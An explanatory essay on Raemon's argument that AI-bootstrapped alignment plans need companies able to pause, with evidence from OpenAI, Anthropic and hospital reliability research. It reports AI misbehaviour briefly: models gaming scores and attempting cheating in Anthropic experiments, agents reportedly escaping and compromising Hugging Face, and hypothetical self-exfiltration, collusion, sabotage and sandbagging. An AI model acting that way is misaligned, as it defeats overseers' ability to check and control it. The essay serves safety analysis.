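# Raemon's argument that "carefully bootstrapped alignment" is organizationally hard

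## The plan to align AI with the help of AI

Some plans for making powerful AI safe rely on weaker AI to do much of the work, one step at a time. In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, Raemon (2023) argued that such plans succeed only in a company able and willing to stop when the next step looks too dangerous. He thinks AI companies lack the culture for this and that building it takes years.

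Raemon is the pen name of Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, an online forum whose topics include the risks of advanced AI. He published the post there on 17 March 2023. He addressed it to people who run or work at the companies developing the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He gave separate advice to founders, heads of large companies and researchers with little say over strategy, and invited the sceptics among them to write to him. In a comment on the post, he described his own team's style as "move fast and break things" and said the team would have to change its culture considerably before anyone should trust it with powerful AI.

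Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's main technique at the time was to have people rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers they preferred. That works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but on harder tasks they often can't. Few people could find every flaw in a large body of code, for example, and OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) warns that a model may learn to tell its raters what they want to hear. The problem is worse for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and worse still for more capable systems. These difficulties led to the idea of using AI to help with alignment.

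### The four steps

"Carefully bootstrapped alignment" is Raemon's name for a family of plans in which each aligned model helps to align the next. They go roughly like this:

1. The company develops weak AI, which helps it find techniques for aligning stronger AI.
2. It uses those techniques to keep the AI aligned, or at least constrained, while slowly raising its capability, and puts the stronger AI to work on further alignment research.
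3. It has organizational practices good enough that people apply the techniques consistently. If the next model would be too dangerous, it puts the project on pause until it has a better alignment solution.
4. It ends up with powerful, aligned AGI and does something useful with it.

A pause here means not training or deploying stronger models until the company has dealt with a stated danger. Raemon noted that people who propose such plans typically leave the organizational step unstated, and he made it his subject. He had already seen plenty of argument over whether weak AI can help with the hardest parts of alignment, and whether known techniques will still work on a model much more intelligent than its makers. He assumed for the post that they would, and asked what a company using them must be like.

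A company that can stop and a company that can't will look alike for most of the plan. Both train a model, study it, put it to work and train a stronger one. They act differently only when a check finds a problem, and checking doesn't protect a company that would continue regardless. Raemon pointed his readers to an essay by Scott Garrabrant, who argues that nobody should trust a "yes" from a process that can't produce a "no". Raemon wrote that if a company's people are not ready to stop, its plan is in effect "build AGI and cause a catastrophic outcome".

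Suppose a company has a model it trusts and wants to move up to a stronger one. In Raemon's sketch, it already runs several AI research assistants. In the near term these are language models that search existing papers for connections a person might miss. Much later, once the company is confident it can run them safely, they might be weak AGIs with goals of their own. Other AI systems monitor the assistants, and one another, for deception or other odd behaviour. The company also tests all of these systems in staged situations where misbehaving would seem to benefit them. Every time the company is about to make any of them more capable, its decision-makers ask, concretely, whether the next generation is safe to run. Raemon thought this step was central and had not seen the plan's proponents spell it out.

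He listed the risks they should be asking about. The new model might copy itself onto the internet and start gathering resources or improving itself. It might nudge the world into a phase where AI systems collude to disempower humanity, or contribute to a slower catastrophe in which society gets what it can measure instead of what it wants. It might also simulate conscious beings, who might suffer. The last item on his list was failures nobody had thought of yet.

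Raemon conceded that each of these dangers may have seemed unlikely in 2023, and perhaps even ten years later. But any one of them would be enough, so confidence about one is little reassurance about the others. If there were five independent dangers, each with a 5 percent chance of coming about, the chance of at least one would be roughly 23 percent. Somebody therefore has to make it their job to think about the whole list, and an indefinite pause has to be a real option at every step.

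### Where the plan came from

Raemon first heard the plan in a 2022 talk by AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference. Raemon wrote his sketch of the plan mostly from memory and later referred readers to a fuller account by Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt.

Shlegeris (2023) presented a similar plan in a talk, *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*. He imagined a company about to build AI that would transform the economy, with rivals close behind. The company risks a catastrophe caused by somebody else's AI if it holds back, and a takeover by its own AI if it uses that AI freely. He proposed having AI help people evaluate AI, and constructing tests in which a model believes it has a real opportunity to do something terrible. When he published the talk, he regretted its tone. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent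 if companies deployed transformative AI within ten years under such a plan, and he called it totally unacceptable for companies to impose that risk unilaterally. He said he would feel substantially safer if they automated research over a decade instead of rushing through explosive growth in a year. So a proponent of the plan thought its safety depended a good deal on going slowly, which Raemon doubted companies could bring themselves to do.

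The other source was OpenAI's published approach of August 2022, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. OpenAI would train models on human feedback, train further models to assist the humans giving it, and finally train models to do alignment research. The assistance already helped a little. When a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, people found 50 percent more flaws in them. The three researchers hoped that people would eventually spend most of their time reviewing research that AI had produced, because they thought judging such work was much easier than doing it. They acknowledged that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to run unaligned, so the help would come too late. They set no condition under which OpenAI would stop, so Raemon's complaint about an unstated assumption is fair, at least for this document.

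*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a March 2022 post in which Leike described a further difficulty. A system that can do alignment research may be close to one that speeds up AI progress faster than alignment progress, because the everyday work in the two fields is so similar.

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to pursue the plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and running many copies of it to align systems far smarter than people. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would lead the team. It aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, using 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

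The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 both its leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved it and reassigned its roughly 25 members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One of them said nobody had settled how to calculate the share, so it could have meant 20 percent every year or almost nothing until the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike said publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever made no such complaint. In his parting message, quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman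 and Kahn, 2024), he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with the rest of its research (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

Leike's criticism carries some weight because he co-wrote the technical plan. He publicly attributed his departure to OpenAI's priorities, culture and allocation of chips, and did not say that the techniques had failed.

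### The plan in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI kept the plan after the team ended. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced strong progress towards building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision on both alignment and making models more capable. OpenAI also said that where it finds the risk of proceeding unacceptable, it will respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. That wording leaves OpenAI to judge which risks are unacceptable. It reported having already halted one kind of training for two weeks.

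OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company was not prioritizing its models' mathematical ability in particular, because it felt more urgency about automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research behind better AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *An Alien Mind, Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026) that those two goals look like nearly the same technology. Leike had the same worry in 2022. It makes the pause harder to do without, because if the tool that helps with alignment also brings the next model sooner, a company gains time for alignment only by choosing to pause.

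Anthropic, which has had a written framework for scaling, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023, has run experiments that resemble a single step of the plan on a small scale. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first, in which nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one as teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days. The copies' best method then produced no statistically significant improvement on one of Anthropic's production models, and some of the copies tried to game the scoring.

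Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes a test closer to the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on a set of alignment tests, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic wrote that it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. A monitoring model found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the wider study, which covered ten kinds of alignment failure. The technical report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), makes clear that public benchmarks can already measure these failures.

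Outsiders describe the companies' strategy similarly. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls using AI to boost safety research the companies' main alignment strategy. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope, according to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), is that AIs will find the solution while AI progress is at its fastest. Dickens (2025), in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, considers this strategy an admission of defeat. He argues that the companies do not expect to solve the problem themselves and are counting on a method that nobody has ever used.

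### The technical dispute that Raemon set aside

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) examines whether the method can work at all. The goal he considers is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He reasons that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build this AI, which would then help them do the rest much faster. The main difficulty is checking the AI's work, because it may flatter its evaluators or exploit flaws in the test, or they may be unable to judge its output. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that experiments can test, since people have a good record of judging ordinary science. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to plan for or whether an overall case for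 safety holds up, because it can be checked only by thinking and arguing, and experts continue to disagree. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the means of checking everything else. An AI that is secretly pursuing power could spoil even that, by sabotaging its research or holding back its best efforts. Anthropic's experiments do not settle whether the method can work, because they tested an easy case in which the AI had a score to maximize. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) also warns against lumping together experimental research, conceptual research, and the hands-on work of making a particular model more aligned, because each needs different things before AI can take it over.

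Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at success, but some of the failures he takes most seriously have little to do with technical problems. A company might get automated researchers and then not give them enough time, computing power, staff or attention from its leaders. He writes that he has no clever answer to this, that people have to put in the work and make the time, and that holding back on capabilities "remains extremely important".

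## Why the post says organizations will struggle to stop

Before writing the post, Raemon talked to researchers and middle managers at AI companies about what a careful plan would demand of them. They all agreed that it would be hard. They disagreed with him about whether a company can hire many people and still be easy to steer, and whether it can speed up now and pause later without a plan for stopping that its staff know and accept. They also disagreed about whether employees would follow the safety procedures or only claim to support them, and they seemed to feel less urgency than he did about settling the details. His reasons in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* come partly from his time as a manager and from a decade of trying to change how groups work.

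### Obstacles to a pause

Working carefully is slow and irritating, and researchers who don't believe in the danger see no benefit in it. Raemon expected such people to bypass the procedures or to goodhart them, which means meeting the measure of a goal without achieving the goal. For example, a team that has to pass a safety test before each training run might choose the test it is surest of passing. A company can try to hire only people who take the risk seriously, or to persuade its existing staff, but he thought this difficult too.

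Staff sometimes have good reason to object to safety rules. Raemon thought many security procedures make an organization look careful without making it safer. Engineers who have suffered under overzealous testing rules tend to distrust later rules, including the ones that matter. So a company needs practices that help and that its engineers have good reason to believe in, and he did not think these were easy to find.

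Someone also has to notice when it is time to pause. The failures Raemon worried about are subtle, and people miss subtle things unless they are actively looking. It is even harder for them to notice something that would force them to abandon a major plan. If an ambiguous test result turned up a week before a large training run, everyone involved would want it to be noise.

If the leaders pause, many of their staff will have nothing to do. Raemon had found it hard to think while his staff sat waiting for direction. A manager can tell them to stop work, which is demotivating, or to find something useful to do, in which case some may continue, unsupervised, to make models more capable. Finding proper work for them takes time that the manager needs for the dangerous model. Staff who don't know what the company will do with them in a pause may also fear for their jobs, and their worry makes it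 harder for managers even to prepare for one. Raemon had seen managers put off decisions they knew were right because the conversations were awkward and tense.

Employees' incentives also make pausing harder. According to *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a pause would most hurt the people training the newest models, who often have high status and long-standing connections in the company. They could rally their colleagues and threaten to leave together for a competitor. OpenAI's staff showed this kind of power in 2023, when the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. A commenter added that employees who receive part of their pay as a share of future profits would lose much of that part in a pause, and recommended paying them mainly in money that would keep its value.

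Researchers who disagree with a pause can also quit and do the same work elsewhere. The company that paused has slowed itself down and lost some of its best people to a less careful rival. Contracts that bar staff from joining competitors might help, but Raemon doubted that they worked well in practice. He thought the company needed its leading researchers to understand the danger and agree with the pause.

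All this assumes that the company adopts the careful plan. One team may believe in it while the teams responsible for products and for larger models carry on as before. Dickens, in *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, doubts that companies will give the plan the resources it needs. They already employ many researchers of human-level ability and put most of them to work on making models more capable. He sees no reason to expect them to use human-level AI differently, especially with a competitor a few months behind. A commenter replied that a fixed share might be enough. If a company devotes 5 percent of its resources to alignment throughout, that work also speeds up as its AI improves. Whether it keeps pace depends on how hard alignment is compared with making models more capable. The commenter also thought that a pause of even a few years at that point would improve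 the situation massively but was unlikely to happen.

### What a company could prepare

Some of these obstacles have fairly ordinary remedies. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends warning staff early, for instance by running an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause, and keeping an up-to-date plan for reorganizing the company. Unhappy employees could take paid leave, and each employee might have a "pause role", a research project or team to join if the company stops. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* proposes telling every new employee that the company plans to pause at some point and that their shares may lose much of their value when it does. The company could meanwhile work on narrow AI, such as systems for predicting protein structures or driving cars, and on better products from its existing models.

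People disagreed about how hard the switch would be. The argument for pause roles was partly that large parts of a big company rarely change their work within days or weeks. A commenter replied that software companies reorganize all the time. The commenter said that the people who keep the servers running or clean the data would hardly notice a pause, and that the relatively few researchers probably have ideas for safety projects already. Another commenter, writing as a member of Anthropic, said the company had discussed what it would do if it had to pause but, as far as the commenter knew, had not published any plans.

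These measures would help most with idle teams and staff afraid of losing their jobs, and less with noticing subtle dangers or keeping researchers who are determined to leave. A company also has to put most of them in place before it needs them, and Raemon complained that the people he met seemed to feel less urgency than he did about having a concrete plan.

### Who has to be ready to stop

Raemon wanted everyone with any power in the company to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. He included engineers who do much of the difficult thinking, since they could take what they know to another company. A chief executive who is willing to stop is not enough, because people at every level can get in the way. An engineer can run a safety test carelessly, a manager can delay an awkward conversation, and a researcher can resign.

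A commenter on the post suggested borrowing stop-work authority, a rule in some industries that lets any employee halt work that looks unsafe. Someone replied that this was their dream but still several steps away. With such a rule, an employee who notices a problem wouldn't have to persuade several layers of management before stopping work. It would probably not be enough for the pause Raemon had in mind, because leaving a whole project idle for months is much harder than halting a job for an afternoon, and the company's leaders would still decide when to resume. Employees also have to trust that using the authority won't damage their careers.

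That trust is part of what Raemon meant by culture. He thought the problem was more about culture than process, though he acknowledged that this was perhaps a strong claim too. People building powerful AI step by step have to care about the purpose of the safety process, because those who care only about its wording will goodhart it and cut corners. This is plausible for dangers nobody has thought of yet, since no one can write a specific rule for them, but less convincing for known dangers. For instance, a rule that two people must approve every large training run can do some good even if one of them finds it tiresome.

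In an exchange that began in December 2024, a commenter agreed with Raemon about the difficulty but disagreed about the remedy. The commenter argued that companies need technical checks because culture changes too slowly and people often make mistakes. The commenter proposed that an AI system assess every job researchers submit to the computers that train models and reject any that might produce a dangerous model. Independent organizations would evaluate new models before release, and outsiders would supervise anyone with more than a certain amount of computing power.

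An automatic check would make it harder for an impatient researcher to skip a step. But the company would still have to decide what counts as dangerous, and leaders willing to ignore their staff could override or disable the check. Outside supervision is a stronger answer to Raemon because the company can't simply exempt itself.

### Top three or top seven

Organizational adequacy is an organization's fitness to carry out a dangerous project safely. Raemon thought people at AI companies ranked it somewhere in their top seven priorities, and he wanted it in the top three. Otherwise, he wrote, the company won't achieve it and "will inevitably end up causing catastrophic outcomes".

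Raemon argued that an organization can't have many priorities, and that if it names ten, several will be neglected. Changing a culture takes a lot of attention over a long time, partly because someone has to notice when the new culture is subtly wrong and correct it. The work also needs an owner with the authority to get it done, who need not be the chief executive but must clearly have the chief executive's backing. He did not ask for the work to be the top priority, because a successful company would also need excellent researchers and good operations in other respects.

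Raemon admitted that he might not be able to argue for this persuasively. It came from his own experience, and he didn't expect to convince people whose experience had been different. His reasons support giving the work a powerful owner and much of the leaders' time, but they don't show that making it the third priority is enough or that fourth is too low.

One commenter, rpglover64, thought even the top three was too optimistic, because a company has only one top priority and anything else will too often give way to it. But the commenter thought a company that put organizational adequacy first probably couldn't get started. The commenter referred Raemon to a thread by Dan Luu, a programmer who had worked on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. *Dan Luu on you can only communicate one top priority* recounts that Luu's colleagues thought the biggest risk to Azure was more global outages,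 which could drive major customers away for good. Yet Azure's vice-presidents talked only about speed. They feared that if they asked for both, staff would use reliability as an excuse for shipping late and speed as an excuse for outages. Luu came to agree with them. He had never seen a mixed message work in a major part of a large company, though he had seen it work at a startup.

Raemon partly conceded. He now thought a company could communicate only one top priority to its employees, but a small group of leaders could have several. He said these leaders should regard anything outside their top five as more or less abandoned, and anything outside their top three as very much at risk. He also wondered whether "priority" was the right word for what he wanted.

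Azure's later history is somewhat encouraging for companies that plan to hurry now and be careful later, because it shows that a large organization can change direction. Azure's leaders eventually replaced their message about speed with one about reliability. Luu later found that, by an outside measure, Azure's reliability was above that of Google's cloud service and close to that of Amazon's. But outages are easy to see, and Azure survived the ones it had while its leaders were asking for speed. An AI company would have to change its message before its first serious failure, perhaps because of a test result that half its staff don't believe.

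Raemon advised founders to stay small until they were confident in their culture and had a plan for preserving it as they grew, and to err on the side of staying small longer. He said leaders of large companies should make reshaping the culture an explicit priority, and finish before working on dangerous AGI. He thought researchers and managers without much influence could still improve things a little. He considered better communication between departments, and between senior and junior staff, worthwhile even if the company never gave reliability its full attention.

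### From "hard" to "inevitable"

Raemon did not put numbers on this worry, but invented ones help explain it. Suppose a successful pause requires five things: staff follow the safety procedures, someone notices the danger, the leaders agree to stop, the other teams go along with it, and the key researchers stay. If each is 80 percent likely and they are independent, the chance of all five is about 33 percent (0.8^5). The chance of success also falls with repeated decisions. A company with a 95 percent chance of deciding correctly at each of ten steps has only about a 60 percent chance of getting all ten right. It would need to be about 99 percent reliable at each step to have a 90 percent chance overall.

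The five conditions are probably not independent, because a good culture makes all of them more likely. Suppose two-thirds of companies have a good culture, in which each condition is 95 percent likely, and the rest have a bad one, in which each is 50 percent likely. Each condition is still 80 percent likely on average, but the chance that all five hold at a randomly chosen company rises from 33 to about 53 percent. That chance is 77 percent at a company with a good culture and 3 percent at one with a bad culture. The general outlook is therefore less bleak than it would be if the conditions were independent, and Raemon has more reason to care about culture. The ten decisions are not independent either, since largely the same people, with the same blind spots, would make them.

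Multiplying the chances also assumes that a single failure ruins everything. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky, who has helped build several organizations, rejects the view that people will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several difficult goals. In *Success without dignity*, he expects even the best AI companies to have many incompetent or reckless people doing frightening things. But he thinks most successful human ventures look messy up close, and that a mosquito net with holes in it may still prevent malaria. He thinks aligning AI of roughly human ability might be easy, but might also be fiendishly hard. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 percent even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries, so he does not consider failure inevitable.

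Raemon was not consistent about the word. In his advice to large companies, he wrote that those that fail to change in time will "likely" cause a catastrophe. His reasons better support "likely". They make it more probable that a company will carry on when it should stop, but a catastrophe also requires that the model is dangerous, that the remaining safeguards fail, and that nobody outside the company steps in. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent in the scenario with the most will to prevent it and 75 percent in the one with almost no dedicated effort. By those estimates, a company's willingness to act matters a great deal, but there is a 25 percent chance of avoiding takeover even with almost no effort.

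Companies can sometimes stop, too. In 2026, OpenAI paused development of new models, but only in part, and only after its agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

In January 2025, another commenter accepted most of what Raemon had written about pauses but concluded that, because pausing is so hard, developers have to get alignment mostly right before they need to pause. The commenter thought this was feasible for AI that follows instructions, because people could question such a system about its own alignment and correct it during the kind of short pause that companies might accept. The commenter still put humanity's chances at only around 50 percent.

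Dickens thinks the plan is unacceptable whether or not a company can stop. In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, published in November 2025, he compares it to planning a moon landing before anyone has invented metalworking. The engineers have only wooden rockets and don't know what material could withstand the burning fuel, but they promise that they are making progress because they have moved from maple to oak. He thinks the best defence of the plan is that some other company would otherwise build superintelligence even more recklessly. He still thinks that defence is wrong, but he would respect companies more if they made it openly. He wants them to admit in their safety plans that the risk is frighteningly high, and to push for worldwide rules that would let them stop taking it. Raemon assumed for the sake of argument that the techniques would work. If Dickens is right that nobody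 should rely on them, a company with the culture Raemon wanted should stop before it starts the plan.

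## Evidence from hospitals, biology labs and other hazardous work

Raemon also drew on research into high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run complex, hazardous operations with very few serious failures. The original studies looked at a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. Such a carrier operates both an airfield and a nuclear plant, and many of its crew are about twenty years old with little training.

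### How some organizations avoid disaster

In *Managing the Unexpected*, first published in 2001, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe set out five principles that such organizations follow:

- **Preoccupation with failure:** people treat a close call as a sign that something is wrong, even after years without an accident.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** they look for differences between problems that seem alike.
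- **Sensitivity to operations:** those doing the work report small deviations while these are still easy to fix.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they expect errors and prepare to contain them.
- **Deference to expertise:** in a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank.

Chassin and Loeb (2013) add in *High-Reliability Health Care* that an HRO's highest priority is near-perfect safety. Raemon asked only that AI companies make safety one of their top three priorities.

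Raemon spent about ten hours on this research in 2022 and published rough notes, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*. He thought that AI companies could usefully track their failures, audit their own practices and avoid oversimplifying. He was less sure about deference to expertise, because the people best at designing AI may not be the best at thinking about its dangers. Resilience is also a doubtful fit, because it depends on people containing an error after it happens. That may not be possible in Raemon's worst cases, such as a model that copies itself onto the internet.

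Other scholars doubt that good organization can prevent disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards can make things worse by adding complexity. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and close calls with US nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's explained the record better.

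Weick and Sutcliffe agree with Perrow that complex, tightly coupled systems are more likely to go wrong, but they think people can compensate by paying closer attention. If Perrow is right, a better culture would lower the risk from powerful AI but might not make it acceptable. In the plan Raemon described, AI systems monitor one another, and together they might form the kind of system Perrow worried about.

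### Eight years in Iowa

Much of the research that Raemon found was about hospitals, some of which had begun copying HROs around 2007. His main example in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* was Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa. It had set out to reduce serious safety events, which are departures from the standard of care that reach a patient and do more than minor harm. Raemon used a graph of their rate to argue roughly as follows:

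1. Genesis needed about eight years of work on its management and culture to become much safer.
2. AI companies would probably find it harder, because hospitals get clear feedback and nobody who works in one wants to kill a patient.
3. AGI may arrive in less than eight years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had put the odds of AGI by 2030 at 50/50.
4. A company that plans to build AGI carefully, and is not already highly reliable, should therefore start changing now.

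Genesis took eight years. At that pace, a company that started in March 2023, when Raemon published the post, would finish in March 2031, and one that started in December 2026 would finish in late 2034.

The graph comes from *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (Cropper, Harb and colleagues, 2018), which reported a steady drop in serious events over nine years. During that time, Genesis introduced safety rounds, short safety meetings, safety coaches and rewards for staff who caught problems. According to Raemon's notes, the events fell to zero. But the study covers one hospital system, and four of its five authors worked there. It also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the program's effect from everything else that changed over the nine years.

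Raemon wrote in the post that he wasn't sure he believed the hospitals' claims, and in his notes he had wondered whether Genesis might have reached zero by improving the metric rather than what it was meant to measure. In a later review of those notes, he said he didn't know whether his use of the graph was reasonable. He assumed the graph was "exaggerated and confused" but still thought it suggested a lower bound on how long such a change takes.

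One slow case can't establish a lower bound, though, because other organizations may be faster. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Reducing Serious Safety Events* (Ehret, Hemway and colleagues, 2025) describes a New York children's hospital that introduced safety meetings on four wards in July 2023. Its rate of serious safety events was zero from June 2024 until the data ended in January 2025. This is also weak evidence, because a small hospital unit can go several months without a serious event by luck, and this one already had safety coaches. Genesis also improved steadily, so its patients were presumably safer well before the eighth year.

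Raemon's advice to start now would hold even if change took less than eight years. A company that needs three years to change and expects AGI in four must start within a year. Chassin and Loeb of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, offer better support for his advice than the eight-year figure does. In 2013 they knew of no well-documented blueprint for making an unreliable organization highly reliable and keeping it so. They also warned against trying to do it all at once. If every hospital worker suddenly began reporting every hazard, managers would have far more reports than they could act on. A company that leaves the change until just before a dangerous model arrives could have the same problem.

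### What larger studies found

Lyren, Brilli and Zieker (2017), in *Children's hospitals' solutions for patient safety collaborative impact on hospital-acquired harm*, followed a network of 33 American children's hospitals for three years. All but one supplied enough data, and 21 took part in culture work meant to reduce serious safety events. The average rate of these events fell from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days (one patient in hospital for one day). Over 500,000 patient days, that would mean 26 serious events instead of 38.5.

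This is a sizeable improvement in much less than eight years. But the hospitals had volunteered and paid to join, so they were probably keener than most to improve. The study also compared them only with their own earlier record, and hospitals in general may have been getting safer anyway.

Coffey, Marino and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Hospital-Acquired Harm Outcomes and Membership*, checked for this in 99 hospitals from the same network. They looked at eight common kinds of harm, such as infections and falls. After allowing for trends that had begun before each hospital joined, they found that joining was associated with improvement in three of the eight. The earlier study, without that adjustment, had found improvement in eight of nine. So the program probably helped, but less than the before-and-after figures suggest.

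Raemon believes that culture makes the difference. For *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) asked hospitals in the network to rate themselves on leadership, safety culture and methods for improving their work. In the 25 hospitals with usable data, safety culture scores ran from 10 to 20, and each extra point was associated with 37 percent lower odds of being in a worse quarter of the group for patient harm. The leadership, improvement methods and overall high-reliability scores did not predict harm.

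This is the result in the hospital research that most favours Raemon, but the evidence is weak. The sample was small, only one of the four scores showed a relationship, and people at hospitals that harm fewer patients may rate their culture more highly for that reason. The lack of a relationship for the other scores is not conclusive either. Only 5 of 33 hospitals had gone two years without a major upheaval such as a merger or a change of leaders, and Randall and colleagues thought this disruption might have hidden the benefits.

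The largest comparison comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans. Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework*, compared 18 sites that began an HRO program in 2019 with 121 that began it in 2020 and 2021. The 18 early sites improved more on teamwork, on treating staff fairly after mistakes and on openness about errors, and their staff reported more safety events. The groups did not differ significantly in serious safety events. Because both groups adopted the program, the study could easily have missed a benefit they shared.

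Less serious harm rose slightly at the 18 sites while it fell at the others. In *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026) think this is probably because staff at the 18 sites became better at noticing and reporting harm. They reviewed eleven studies and concluded that HRO programs are associated with safer care, though they did not grade the studies for quality.

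*A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022) describes a trial at a single veterans' hospital. According to the review, reports of near misses that could have caused serious harm fell from 103.9 to 41.9 per 10,000 patients over three years, but the number of events that did cause serious harm did not change significantly. These figures don't support the review's decision to count the trial among those that found fewer serious events.

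*Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2025), a further study of veterans' facilities, suggests that culture changes slowly. It used a 2024 staff survey to score 124 facilities from 1 to 5 on how well HRO practices had taken hold. Facilities that began in 2019 averaged 3.83, and those that began two or three years later averaged 3.75. Staff at the longer-running sites were no less likely to injure themselves while lifting or moving patients. Smaller facilities scored higher than larger ones, which fits Raemon's advice to stay small, but the difference was tiny.

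Together these studies suggest that a large organization can improve its safety culture within a few years, though often only a little, and that this may or may not reduce disasters. The gains can also be temporary. Ehret and colleagues report that serious events had recently become more common at children's hospitals across the US, largely because a surge of patients in the winter of 2022–23 had worsened staff turnover. An AI company that doubles its staff in a year would similarly have many employees who never learned its safety habits.

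### Why AI companies have no such rate

Even in hospitals, serious events are hard to count. For *Variability in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children’s Hospitals*, Poppy, Ziniel and Hyman (2022) asked hospitals in a children's hospital network to classify seven short case descriptions. In one case, a pump that was giving a heart patient adrenaline failed, and the hospital had no record of maintaining it after earlier faults. Of the hospitals that judged this a departure from good practice, 57 percent called it a serious safety event. Most of these hospitals used the same classification system. Poppy and colleagues advise caution in comparing hospitals by their rates of serious safety events.

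Serious events are also too rare for a single hospital to measure its progress quickly. A hospital with 100,000 patient days a year would expect its serious events to fall from about eight to about five if it matched the improvement in the children's network. Chance alone typically moves a count of eight up or down by almost three, so the hospital couldn't tell from one year's figures whether its program had worked. It would have to wait several years or pool its data with other hospitals.

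An AI company is much worse off, because the event it most needs to avoid has never happened and might be impossible to recover from. Suppose it has released ten models without a catastrophe, and that each had the same independent chance of causing one. That chance could still have been as high as 26 percent, since at that rate all ten models would turn out safe about 5 percent of the time (0.74^10). A good record with earlier, less capable models is even weaker evidence about the next one if it is far more capable.

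The company could count near misses instead, such as models that deceive their testers or safety checks that staff skip. This is worth doing, and the first HRO principle recommends it. But a rising count might mean that models are becoming more dangerous or that staff are becoming more honest, as at the veterans' hospitals. Companies would also need to agree on what to count and what to divide it by, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a patient day.

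### Biology labs

Raemon thought biology labs might be a better comparison than hospitals, especially labs doing gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more infectious or more harmful to study it. The one former biology lab worker he had talked to said there were plenty of rules, with stricter ones for more dangerous experiments. But the worker also said that people generally put in as little effort on safety as they could get away with, and that the heads of labs argued for the least demanding safety category they could justify. Raemon thought AI companies were far less careful than these labs.

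He added that the covid pandemic seemed fairly likely to have started with a lab leak, which would mean that even the precautions biology labs took were not enough. The origin of the pandemic remains disputed, and his argument is weaker if there was no lab leak.

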